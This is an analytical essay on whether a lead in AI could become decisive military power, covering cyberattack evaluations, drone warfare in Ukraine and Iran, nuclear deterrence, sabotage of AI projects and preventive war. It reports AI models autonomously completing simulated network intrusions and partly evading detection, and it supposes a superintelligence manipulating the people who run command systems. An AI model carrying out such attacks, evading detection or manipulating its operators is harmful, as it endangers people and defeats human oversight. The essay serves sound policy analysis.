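The benefit of faster research depends on how much of a weapon's development time is spent on research. Suppose a new missile takes fifteen years: five for research and design, four for testing, and six for building the factories and training the crews. If AI makes research and design ten times as fast, the missile still takes ten and a half years.

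Over a longer period, the effect could be enormous. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast. By 2040, navies would have a century's worth of progress, and the US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of the submarines it already plans to build. Nobody knows whether AI will speed up science this much. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI might even slow science down by making good predictions from flawed theories, which researchers would then keep for longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger but find very few measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

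Rapid progress can also hurt the leader by making its existing weapons obsolete. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that the weapons the United States plans to buy cannot by themselves protect it from new threats that AI creates.

Cyberattacks could turn an AI lead into military power soonest because they need no new factories. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to capture, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. That version also completed a second simulation, which no model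 had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks had no active defenders, and the tests began after the attacker had got in. Defenders could make a large difference even if they rarely noticed the attacker. If they had a 5% chance of catching the attacker at each step, the attacker would get through all 32 steps unseen only about 19% of the time. A success rate of 60% would then fall to about 12%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar weakness in a newer OpenAI model, which succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52% of the tests of evading detection, barely more than its predecessor's 51%. The model also could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

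A military network may not be connected to the internet, in which case an attacker may need a spy or a compromised supplier to reach it. The effects of a cyberattack can end once the defenders repair their systems, so the attacker needs forces ready to exploit the disruption before then.

The third route, mass production, depends more on industry than on software. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, reports in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. A Pentagon programme begun in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems produced only hundreds. The Pentagon now plans to spend more than $1 billion on 340,000 drones by 2027, and the army wants at least a million by 2028. American-made drones cost far more than Chinese ones and often still contain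 Chinese parts, a dependence that better guidance software does not remove.

AI already helps with military intelligence and planning. American forces used language models to rank targets and plan strikes in Iran, sometimes redirecting aircraft in mid-flight. Pruet and colleagues describe how a modest improvement in planning could suddenly become decisive. Suppose a move looks attractive but turns out badly twelve decisions later. A staff that can look only ten decisions ahead will make the move, while one that can look fifteen ahead will avoid it and can set such traps for its enemy.

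War is less predictable than a board game. A planner that predicts each of twelve decisions correctly 90% of the time will get all twelve right only 28% of the time. With 95% accuracy, it would get all twelve right 54% of the time. A plan is also only useful if the army has enough fuel and ammunition to carry it out.

### Quality against numbers

A country that leads in software could face one that builds many more weapons. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed a simple way to compare their forces during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers of units on each side. Each unit of A destroys a units of B per hour, and each unit of B destroys b units of A:

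dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes their right-hand sides equal. Therefore aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, and the side with the larger term at the start wins. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a force's fighting strength is the quality of its units times the square of their number.

A larger force has two advantages, because it fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 300 drones fight 100 of equal quality, the larger force wins with about 283 left. To make the fight even, each of the 100 would have to be nine times as effective.

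Lanchester's square law makes it hard for a software leader to compensate for weak manufacturing. If the United States had its planned 340,000 drones and faced a country with four million, each American drone would have to be about 138 times as effective as an opposing one. With a million American drones, each would still have to be 16 times as effective. Software that doubles each drone's effectiveness helps only as much as having 41% more drones.

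Software could also reduce the number of enemy drones able to fight. If the enemy had three times as many drones, a cyberattack that disabled two-thirds of them would be worth as much as a ninefold improvement in quality. Better intelligence could help the smaller side fight the enemy's drones one group at a time. If 100 drones fought three groups of 100 one after another, they would need to be only three times as good as the enemy's, instead of the nine times needed against all 300 at once.

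The law assumes that every unit can find and fire at every enemy. Persistent drones over the front in Ukraine have made it hard for either side to mass its forces, according to Scharre, so fighting there often breaks up into small encounters. The law also assumes that a unit keeps firing until the enemy destroys it, but many cheap drones explode on their first target. The damage they do is roughly the number of drones times the chance that each one hits, so a side with a third as many drones needs to be only three times as accurate to do equal damage. That isn't always possible, because if 40% of the larger side's drones hit, the smaller side cannot match it even if all of its own hit.

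None of the basic versions of the equations fitted real battles particularly well either when Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tested them in 2004 on daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes in the Second World War. The square law is therefore more useful as a warning against underestimating the importance of numbers than as a way to predict who wins. Ferguson (2025), writing in the Texas National Security Review, similarly argues that armed forces should be more cautious about using unmanned weapons to justify cutting troop numbers.

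### What drones and AI changed in Ukraine

Drones now cause most casualties in Ukraine. They accounted for 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties in September, or about 71%, according to Ukrainian figures in Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). The Ukrainian defence ministry says it checks every drone hit on video, but the figures come from one side in the war. Latvian intelligence estimates that drones cause 70–80% of casualties on both sides, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*.

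People still fly most of these drones by remote control, and many Ukrainian models use AI only for the last few hundred metres, when jamming breaks the link with the pilot. The casualty figures are therefore much better evidence of the effect of cheap drones than of the effect of AI.

The number of Ukrainian strikes with AI-guided drones rose tenfold in 2026, according to defence ministry figures in Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Without a starting number, though, this shows little about their share of all strikes. Some drones can now find their own targets instead of only following one that a pilot has picked. Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026) describes the Hornet, which can do this in an area more than 100 miles from where it is launched. Russia also uses AI-equipped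 drones, but the military analyst Rob Lee says in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) that their target recognition still makes many mistakes.

Ukraine's early lead in drones did not last. By June 2026, Russia could produce more than 15,000 small attack drones a day, according to a Russian deputy prime minister cited in Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026). That was about as many as it made in a month in 2023. Ukraine claimed in early 2026 that it could make more than eight million a year. Both figures are for capacity, and neither side discloses how many drones it uses.

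Air defence shows how numbers can overwhelm a system that works well. By September 2025, Russia had launched more than 34,000 long-range drones and decoys that year, almost nine times as many as in the same period of 2024, according to 24 Канал's *Украина потеряла преимущество в дронах* (2025). Ukraine says it stopped 88% of them, down from almost 93% in 2024. If these figures are right, the number getting through rose about fifteenfold, mostly because Russia launched more.

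Both sides in Ukraine have become better at killing, but neither has won. Ukrainian drones can hit vehicles up to 20 kilometres from the front, so tanks are now rare there. Latvian intelligence concludes that drones make the fighting more dynamic locally but a strategic breakthrough less likely. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War disagrees that the war is a stalemate, because Ukraine's long-range drones are pushing Russian supplies further from the front. If the Latvian view is right, cheap drones would help a weaker country defend itself more than they would help the leading country conquer it.

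Ukraine also depends on technology it does not control. In November 2026, new speed limits on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, made it harder for Ukrainian crews to shoot down Russian drones. After three days, every mission using the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. A country that leads in satellites or AI services could gain similar power over any army that relies on them.

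### What happened in the war with Iran

The United States fought Iran for 39 days, from 28 February to 8 April 2026. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, while Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. The Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and killed seven American service members. Although the United States was much stronger by every measure, the Iranian government was still in power and still tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz when Scharre wrote his article.

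Defence was expensive. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, roughly 114 times as much as an Iranian Shahed drone, which costs about $35,000. That ratio overstates Iran's advantage, because a $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a $300 million aircraft like the one Iran destroyed. But the United States also used about half its Patriot missiles and between 50% and 80% of its interceptors for THAAD, another missile defence system, and replacing them will take years. AI could help American planners find targets within minutes but could not give them more interceptors.

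Iran's cost advantage may last only until the United States can build cheaper interceptors in large numbers. One newer model, Merops, costs about $15,000, less than half as much as a Shahed drone.

### Would a lead of months be decisive?

Scharre concludes that the technologies now changing war are narrowing the American advantage. Any country can obtain cheap drones, and Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months. He thinks militaries will gain more from adopting AI quickly than from having it first. He compares this with the aircraft carrier, which Britain pioneered before the Japanese and American navies learned to use it better.

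Scharre's evidence is persuasive that weaker countries can inflict damage, but less so that they are a match for stronger ones. Iran could not stop the American strikes. Scharre also compares computing power today to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age, because it limits how much AI a country can use. If he is right, the large American lead in computing is a military advantage even when both sides have equally good models. Much of the American weakness in drones comes from how the Pentagon buys weapons, which it could change. In 2007 it made vehicles that could survive roadside bombs a priority, and it fielded 10,000 of them in about eighteen months.

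Aschenbrenner argues the opposite in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be decisive. If an intelligence explosion is rapid, he thinks a lead of only months could be enough, perhaps even to disarm a nuclear power.

He compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks an American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. If each side had started with 3,000 tanks and the square law had applied, those losses would imply that a coalition tank was about 49 times as effective as an Iraqi one, enough to overcome a sevenfold disadvantage in numbers. But aircraft destroyed many of the Iraqi tanks, and weeks of bombing had weakened the Iraqi army before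 the ground war began. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that coalition technology was so effective partly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly.

Aschenbrenner's figures support a large military advantage more strongly for an AI lead of years than for one of months. If AI makes military technology advance ten times as fast, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the size of the gap in the Gulf War. A lead of seven months equals about six years. That would still be unusually large, since Biddle found that the average technology gap in land wars from 1956 to 1992 was less than three years. For a seven-month lead to equal 20 years of ordinary progress, technology would have to advance about 34 times as fast as usual, and the leader would have to build the resulting weapons before its lead ran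 out.

Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might need only hacking, biological weapons or small drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, none of which requires much industry. The case that a lead of months in AI would become a military lead therefore rests mainly on such weapons. AISI's results show rapid progress in hacking, but no model has yet been shown to be capable of disabling a well-defended military. A country a few months behind could also use its own AI to find and fix flaws in its networks, although this might come too late if the leader's systems had improved far beyond its own.

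Aschenbrenner also cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which defenders intercepted about 99% of 300 missiles, as a recent example of superior technology winning. The 2026 war involved more than twenty times as many missiles and drones and badly depleted American interceptor stocks. Aschenbrenner would reply that robot factories could produce millions of interceptors. They might, but his argument would then depend on an industrial expansion that takes much longer than a few months.

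### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

During its atomic monopoly, the United States also had by far the largest economy, with more than a quarter of world output and, by some estimates, about half of the world's manufacturing. Yet it did not take control of the Soviet Union or prevent communist takeovers in Eastern Europe. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air instead of using the bomb.

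The American atomic arsenal was limited even while no other country had one. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble a bomb, and only about thirty bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths but no surrender, and thought the Soviet army would still be able to advance into Western Europe.

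The number of American atomic bombs doubled about every ten months between 1946 and 1948. That is slightly faster than the yearly doubling Davidson expects for machines and factories just after AGI, but it was too slow to give the United States a decisive advantage before its monopoly ended. American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the next month, after considerable help from spies. A government that expects its lead to last for years has less reason to take a great risk immediately.

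The United States never had a decisive advantage during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, so those years are weak evidence of what it would have done with one. The early 1950s are slightly better evidence of restraint. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had perhaps a hundred, yet the United States did not attack. But a war could have devastated its European allies, so it may have been deterred by fear of the consequences rather than acting out of restraint.

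Atomic bombs could destroy a city but not govern it. Controlling the Soviet Union would have required an enormous occupying army, and the United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later. The US air campaign against Iran in 2026 had the same limitation, since thousands of strikes left the government in power. Autonomous weapons could remove this limitation if they could hold ground without human soldiers. In April 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, according to Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026). Occupying a country is far harder than taking one position, and no army has yet done it with machines alone.

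## Whether nuclear deterrence would hold against a state with far better AI

Even if a country leading in AI had machines that could occupy other countries, its strongest rivals would still have nuclear weapons. To dominate them, it would have to overcome their second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack.

A second-strike capability lets a poor country deter a much richer one without matching its arsenal or being able to win a war. The poor country only has to keep enough weapons safe to destroy some of the attacker's cities, because an attacker could gain very little that would be worth that loss. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could change this in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?". Winter-Levy told 80,000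 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet American leverage over Russia is limited on the issues Russia cares about most.

A threat to start a nuclear war is credible only when a country is defending something vital, such as its territory or the survival of its government. Nuclear weapons would therefore not stop the country leading in AI from outgrowing its rivals or refusing to trade with them. They also directly protect only the nine countries that have them. Other countries would have to hope that a nuclear-armed ally would risk its own cities for them.

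In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not make it much easier to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state. Even an attacker with highly effective drone swarms would risk its own cities. To remove that risk, it would have to destroy the other side's weapons before launch, prevent the order to launch them, or intercept them in flight.

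### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Submarines can stay underwater for months, in an ocean that covers tens of millions of square miles. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided without either crew noticing the other in time.

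AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could carry more sensors. The number a navy would need depends mainly on how far away each sensor can detect a submarine. Covering 30 million square miles would take almost ten million sensors with a range of one mile, but about 95,000 with a range of ten miles. AI that extended the range would therefore help far more than AI that made the drones slightly cheaper.

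The other side could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines to create false targets. Russian and Chinese submarines usually stay close to home, where their own navies can destroy an enemy's sensors. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. That forecast would be less reassuring if, as Pruet and colleagues imagine, AI made research on undersea sensors ten times as fast.

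Nuclear deterrents have also been temporarily weak in the past. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But it could never have destroyed the whole Soviet nuclear force.

Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which move between hiding places. AI may be more useful for finding these, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite last detected it. If one warhead can destroy trucks over 50 square kilometres, the attacker would need at least 57 warheads. If AI cut that half hour to five minutes, the area would shrink to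 79 square kilometres, and about two warheads would be enough.

The delay includes the attacking missile's flight time, unless the attacker can keep watching the truck and redirect the missile in flight. The defender can also respond cheaply. A truck that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large after the same delay. Dummy trucks, netting over roads and movement under cloud also make the search harder, and none of them requires advanced AI.

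### Disrupting command systems

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and underground command centres. Some countries' bunkers are 700 metres deep, and better AI would not help a bomb reach them.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to undermine nuclear deterrence, and the hardest to assess. Hackers might blind early-warning systems or delay orders, giving the attacker time to find weapons it had missed. But nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected, and some parts may not be digital. An attacker would also need to stay inside the network undetected for a long time, and a defender who found the intruder might think a nuclear attack was about to begin.

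Even a completely successful attack on a country's command systems might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. These arrangements make such an attack less useful, but they also increase the risk that a false alarm or technical fault starts a war.

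### Intercepting missiles

A missile fired between the United States and Russia or China travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrives in less than 30 minutes. In that time, the defender must detect it, predict its path and hit it. Lalwani thinks American defences could probably stop one long-range missile but would do much worse against many. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

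AI could help missile defence most by telling warheads apart from decoys. Suppose an enemy launches 100 warheads with nine decoys each. A defence that cannot distinguish them has 1,000 targets. If AI recognises 99% of the decoys and 99% of the warheads, only 108 targets remain, but the defence ignores one real warhead, which gets through even if every interceptor hits its target. The AI would also need data on what enemy decoys look like, and the enemy could make its missile tests misleading.

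Missile defences take years to build, so rivals would have time to build more missiles or develop ways round the defences, as Russia is doing with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean. Fearon adds that a country facing a perfect missile shield could try to smuggle nuclear weapons into its enemy's territory in advance. That would restore deterrence, but it would be particularly dangerous because an accident or the discovery of the weapons could cause a crisis.

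### Why a 99% success rate is not enough

Suppose an attacker has to destroy 200 warheads, each in a separate hiding place, and each attack independently has a 99% chance of success. The chance that none survives is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or about 13%. To raise it to 90%, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95% against each warhead.

The result is very different if the warheads survive or are destroyed together, as those on one submarine would. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200.

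| Where the 200 warheads are | Chance that none survives | What usually survives otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| On 200 trucks, one each | 13% | One to four warheads |
| On 10 submarines, 20 each | 90% | 20 warheads |
| On one submarine | 99% | All 200 warheads |

An average of two warheads survive in every row, but the chance that none survive ranges from 13% to 99%. A country with few separate hiding places is therefore in much more danger than one would expect from the size of its arsenal.

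Attacks can also fail together if the attacker uses the same AI system and satellites to choose every target. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the defender has fooled the system, and that each attack would then work only half the time, leaving about 100 of the 200 warheads. The chance of destroying every warhead could never exceed 95%, however accurate the attacks were when the system worked.

An attacker could not reliably measure these probabilities beforehand. To be 95% confident that individual attacks fail less than once in 2,000 attempts, it would need about 6,000 realistic trials without a failure. To be equally confident that the chance of a shared failure was below 5%, it would need 59 flawless rehearsals of the whole operation. It could not conduct even one against the enemy's real forces without risking a nuclear war. It could track enemy submarines in peacetime and record how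 often it lost them, but it would not know about any it had never found. The accuracy of simulations would depend on what the attacker already knew about the enemy's secrets.

Doubt about whether an attack would work would give a president reason to hold back, even if the attack would have succeeded. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

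The attacker's odds improve if it combines several methods. If a missile defence independently stopped 90% of the warheads that survived the first strike, each of the original 200 would have only a 0.1% chance of getting through. The chance that none got through would rise from 13% to 82%. A defence far too weak to stop a full attack could therefore be very useful against the warheads left after a first strike. The attacker would still face an 18% chance of at least one nuclear explosion on its territory, and that figure ignores the possibility that a single fault causes many failures at once.

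### How much far better AI could change

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence is likely to survive AI, because the defender can respond to each improvement. They are less certain about a sudden jump in capability, which Lalwani says could change the calculation. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead could threaten deterrence. He adds that if one side could disarm the other in a first strike, a war between great powers might begin and end within hours.

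Fearon objects that people can defend almost any prediction by imagining AI with unlimited powers. If the defender disconnects its command system from the internet, someone can always suppose that the AI would manipulate the people who run it. He proposes asking what even a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict a general's private coin toss if it lacked the necessary information. He also doubts that it could forecast the result of a complicated attack that nobody had tried. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose book on the subject Fearon cites, likewise doubts that AI would make a disarming strike possible.

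Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They mention a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This is a fair objection to complete confidence in nuclear deterrence, but it does not show which defence would fail. The physical limits and the lack of testing still make a reliable disarming strike seem unlikely on present evidence.

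The speed of a jump in AI capability matters as much as its size, because a threatened country could send more submarines to sea or disperse its missile trucks within days but would need years to build new ones. It could also prepare to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an incoming attack, which would protect its ability to retaliate but make a mistaken launch more likely. After workshops with nuclear and AI experts in 2017, RAND warned of a similar danger, that better AI targeting could lead the threatened country to build more weapons or even attack first (Government Executive, 2018).

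### Deterrence by sabotaging AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes another kind of deterrence, which would operate before any country gained a decisive advantage. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Knowing this, no country would try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and says it already roughly describes the situation between the leading powers.

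Sabotage could escalate in stages. A rival might begin by spying on a project, then use hackers or insiders to damage a training run secretly. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that control a data centre's cooling or power, and finally bomb the data centre. The name for this threat, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), deliberately resembles mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. A country therefore has to know what its rival is doing, decide when the project has become too dangerous, and be able to stop it in time.

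A state may find it difficult to know what a rival is doing with AI. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are calculating. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the Perry World House volume, thinks outside signals alone are unlikely to reveal whether computing serves civilian or military purposes. A better training method could also produce a large advance without any new construction for satellites to detect. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect spies and hackers to provide much of the missing information. That is plausible at present because AI companies cannot keep out the most capable states. But if a company protects its models better from theft, its country's rivals will be able to see less of its work and may become more fearful.

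Deciding when to act is harder still, because AI improves gradually. Unlike a missile launch, an intelligence explosion may have no clear starting point. It isn't obvious whether a foreign government should treat the recent speed-up at Anthropic as a dangerous attempt at dominance or as ordinary business. The proposal treats the automation of AI research as the most dangerous step, which gives governments something specific to watch for. But if progress then became very fast, that warning could come too late. If governments chose an earlier threshold, they would have to threaten war over research that companies everywhere are already doing.

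As a possible improvement, Brundage suggests agreeing on safety and security standards first and threatening force only against serious violations. A state would then know what it had to avoid, and others could more easily agree that it had committed a violation. This would require inspections, which he expects to take time to negotiate and develop.

There is also disagreement about whether sabotage would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that it probably wouldn't, because developers can keep copies of a model in several places and repair a damaged data centre. If each act of sabotage delays a project by three months, and the rival can repeat it every four months, the project still makes one month of progress in every four, so a year's work takes four years. That delay could let the rival catch up, but it would not stop the project permanently. If the developer learned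 to prevent further attacks after the first, the delay would be only three months.

The risk of escalation increases once secret methods fail. The two leaders in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. The best-known attacks on weapons programmes, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the American strikes on Iran in 2025, hit countries without nuclear weapons. Bombing an American data centre would be much riskier than either. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose making the stages of escalation clear in advance, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. These measures could reduce misunderstandings and civilian deaths, but they can't guarantee that a government would treat an attack on its territory as limited.

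If nuclear deterrence works well, it may also protect the AI projects that MAIM is supposed to threaten, because a follower might not dare to bomb the leader's data centres. But a follower that trusts its own nuclear weapons to prevent domination also has less reason to bomb those data centres. The situation becomes dangerous if the follower believes its nuclear weapons deter the leader now but will soon stop doing so.

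### War out of fear of being overtaken

A preventive war is one that a country starts because it expects its position to get worse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that fear of American dominance through AI could cause such a war even if the feared advantage turned out to be impossible. The rival would be acting on what it believed, and the truth might not be discovered until after the war.

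A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let L be the loss a country expects if a rival dominates it, C the cost of starting a war now, and s the chance that the war would prevent domination. Let q be the chance that domination will happen otherwise. The country has a reason to attack if

s × q × L > C.

The chance q depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the rival would get it, and whether the rival would use it to threaten the country's survival. Suppose a government estimates these chances at 50%, 80% and 75%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. Then q is 30%. If L is 100, C is 20 and s is 80%, the expected benefit of war is 24, which is more than C, so the government has a reason to attack. The government would be acting on its 50% estimate even if a decisive advantage were in fact impossible.

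Real governments do not decide on war using such precise numbers, and a war with a nuclear power could easily do more harm than it prevented. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why preventive war might not happen. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and attacking a nuclear-armed country over seemingly harmless research is hard to imagine. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The risk of preventive war would grow if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, or if an AI race worsened an existing dispute, such as the one over Taiwan.

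AI also makes estimates of military strength less reliable. Governments can count missiles, but they have no equally good way to measure the military value of an AI model. Each side might think it could win a war, or one side might not know that hackers had already disabled some of its systems. Brundage adds that the Cold War powers had years to develop rules and hotlines, whereas the balance in AI could seem to change within weeks.

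Experts disagree greatly about how likely preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the low end. No historical case closely resembles the situation. Even the American atomic monopoly differs, because the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Rendall and colleagues think talk of a race could make these dangers worse. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but think it might start if it became convinced the United States was racing to dominate China. They recommend cooperation on AI safety research, which would also reduce the chance of a winner losing control of its own AI. But China's intentions are hard to judge from public evidence, and a government planning for the worst may act without proof.

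### How a leader could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the ability. In the calculation above, lowering the estimated chance that the United States would use its advantage from 75% to 50% reduces the expected benefit of war from 24 to 16, which is less than the cost. If the rival were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, that chance would have to fall below 25% for the cost of war to exceed the benefit. Reassurance is therefore easier while the rival still doubts the technology.

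Promises made today may do little to restrain a country that later dominates the world. The penalty for breaking them might seem large now but be trivial by then, and a new president might have different aims from the one who made them. The same president might also change once overwhelming power became available.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Making it costly to break a promise | A public commitment to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant country may not care about its reputation |
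| Paying a cost now | Spending money or researchers' time on making AI respect sovereignty | An aggressive leader would also pay |
| Paying a continuing cost | Funding the same research for years | An aggressive leader would also pay |
| Risking something valuable | Placing AI chips where another country could destroy them | The loss may be smaller than the gains from domination |
| Removing the ability to attack | AI that refuses to help dominate other countries | Rivals cannot easily check every system |

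Making a sacrifice now can completely fail to signal peaceful intentions. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 40 to a peaceful leader and 100 to an aggressive one, who would later use the peace to dominate the world. If reassuring a rival requires a sacrifice of 30, both leaders will make it, and the rival learns nothing. If it requires 50, only the aggressive leader will make it, so the rival should become more worried when it sees the sacrifice.

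Chips held abroad avoid this problem because the leader loses them only if it breaks its promise, and it could use their computing power remotely in the meantime. It is hard to decide how much the leader should put at risk. One trillion dollars is about 3% of American output today but would be only 0.03% if output grew a hundredfold, so the stake would shrink relative to output unless the leader kept adding to it. A leader powerful enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to take the chips back by force.

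Patell and Guest also discuss ordinary political measures, such as requiring Congress to take part in any decision to strike first. The details of such a requirement would matter a great deal. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A strike by machines might fall outside those terms because it might involve no soldiers and be over within hours. Some forms of reassurance could cause alarm, since new rules for secret AI weapons might lead other countries to think the United States was close to having them.

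Technical limits would be more convincing if rivals could verify them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips that would prove how the chips were used or enforce agreed rules. Two rival blocs could each build one of a pair of processors, and the chip would stop working if the two processors' outputs disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every thousand devices and 1,000 were compromised, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If only one device were compromised, the chance of finding it would be 0.1%, and that device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system. Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several more years to develop, which could be too late if AI advances quickly.

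A rival that expected to catch up within a few years would need a guarantee from the leader only until then. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should concentrate on resilience and avoiding disaster during the transition, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. A rival could apply the same idea by protecting its submarines, launchers and command systems. This would make it less dependent on the leader's promises, provided that the leader did not mistake the preparations for an attack.

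## What changes when one command controls a large autonomous force

Some promises that might reassure a rival, such as letting Congress vote before a first strike, work only if a president cannot bypass them by giving orders directly to machines. With a human army, a ruler depends on many people. An order to seize a parliament passes from a minister through generals, colonels and captains to the soldiers who have to drive there and shoot. Any of them can refuse, claim that the trucks have broken down, call a journalist or change sides.

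Autonomous weapons choose their own targets, so a ruler who used them could do without most of these people. This might create a single command, in which one person or a very small group can direct a whole force without the cooperation of many others.

Suppose 50 officers must each comply with an order, and each independently refuses with a probability of 5%. The chance that the order succeeds is

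0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08,

or about 8%. If only one officer has to comply, it is 95%. Secrecy depends on numbers in the same way. If each person who knows about a plot leaks it with a probability of 2%, a plot among 50 people stays secret 36% of the time and one among three people 94% of the time.

Real refusals are not independent, because officers hear the same news, fear the same punishments and watch what the others do. Suppose that nine times out of ten, all 50 officers think the order is legitimate, and each has a 0.1% chance of refusing. The tenth time, they all doubt it, and each has a 49% chance of refusing, so the order almost certainly fails. The average refusal rate is still about 5%, but the order now succeeds 86% of the time, because it nearly always gets through when the officers think it is legitimate.

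The 8% figure also applies only if the commander needs all 50 officers. If they decide independently and he has time to replace each one who refuses with one other person, who is equally likely to refuse, his chance of success rises from 8% to 88%. If instead any 40 of the 50 are enough, it rises to more than 99.9%.

### Soldiers who refused and soldiers who obeyed

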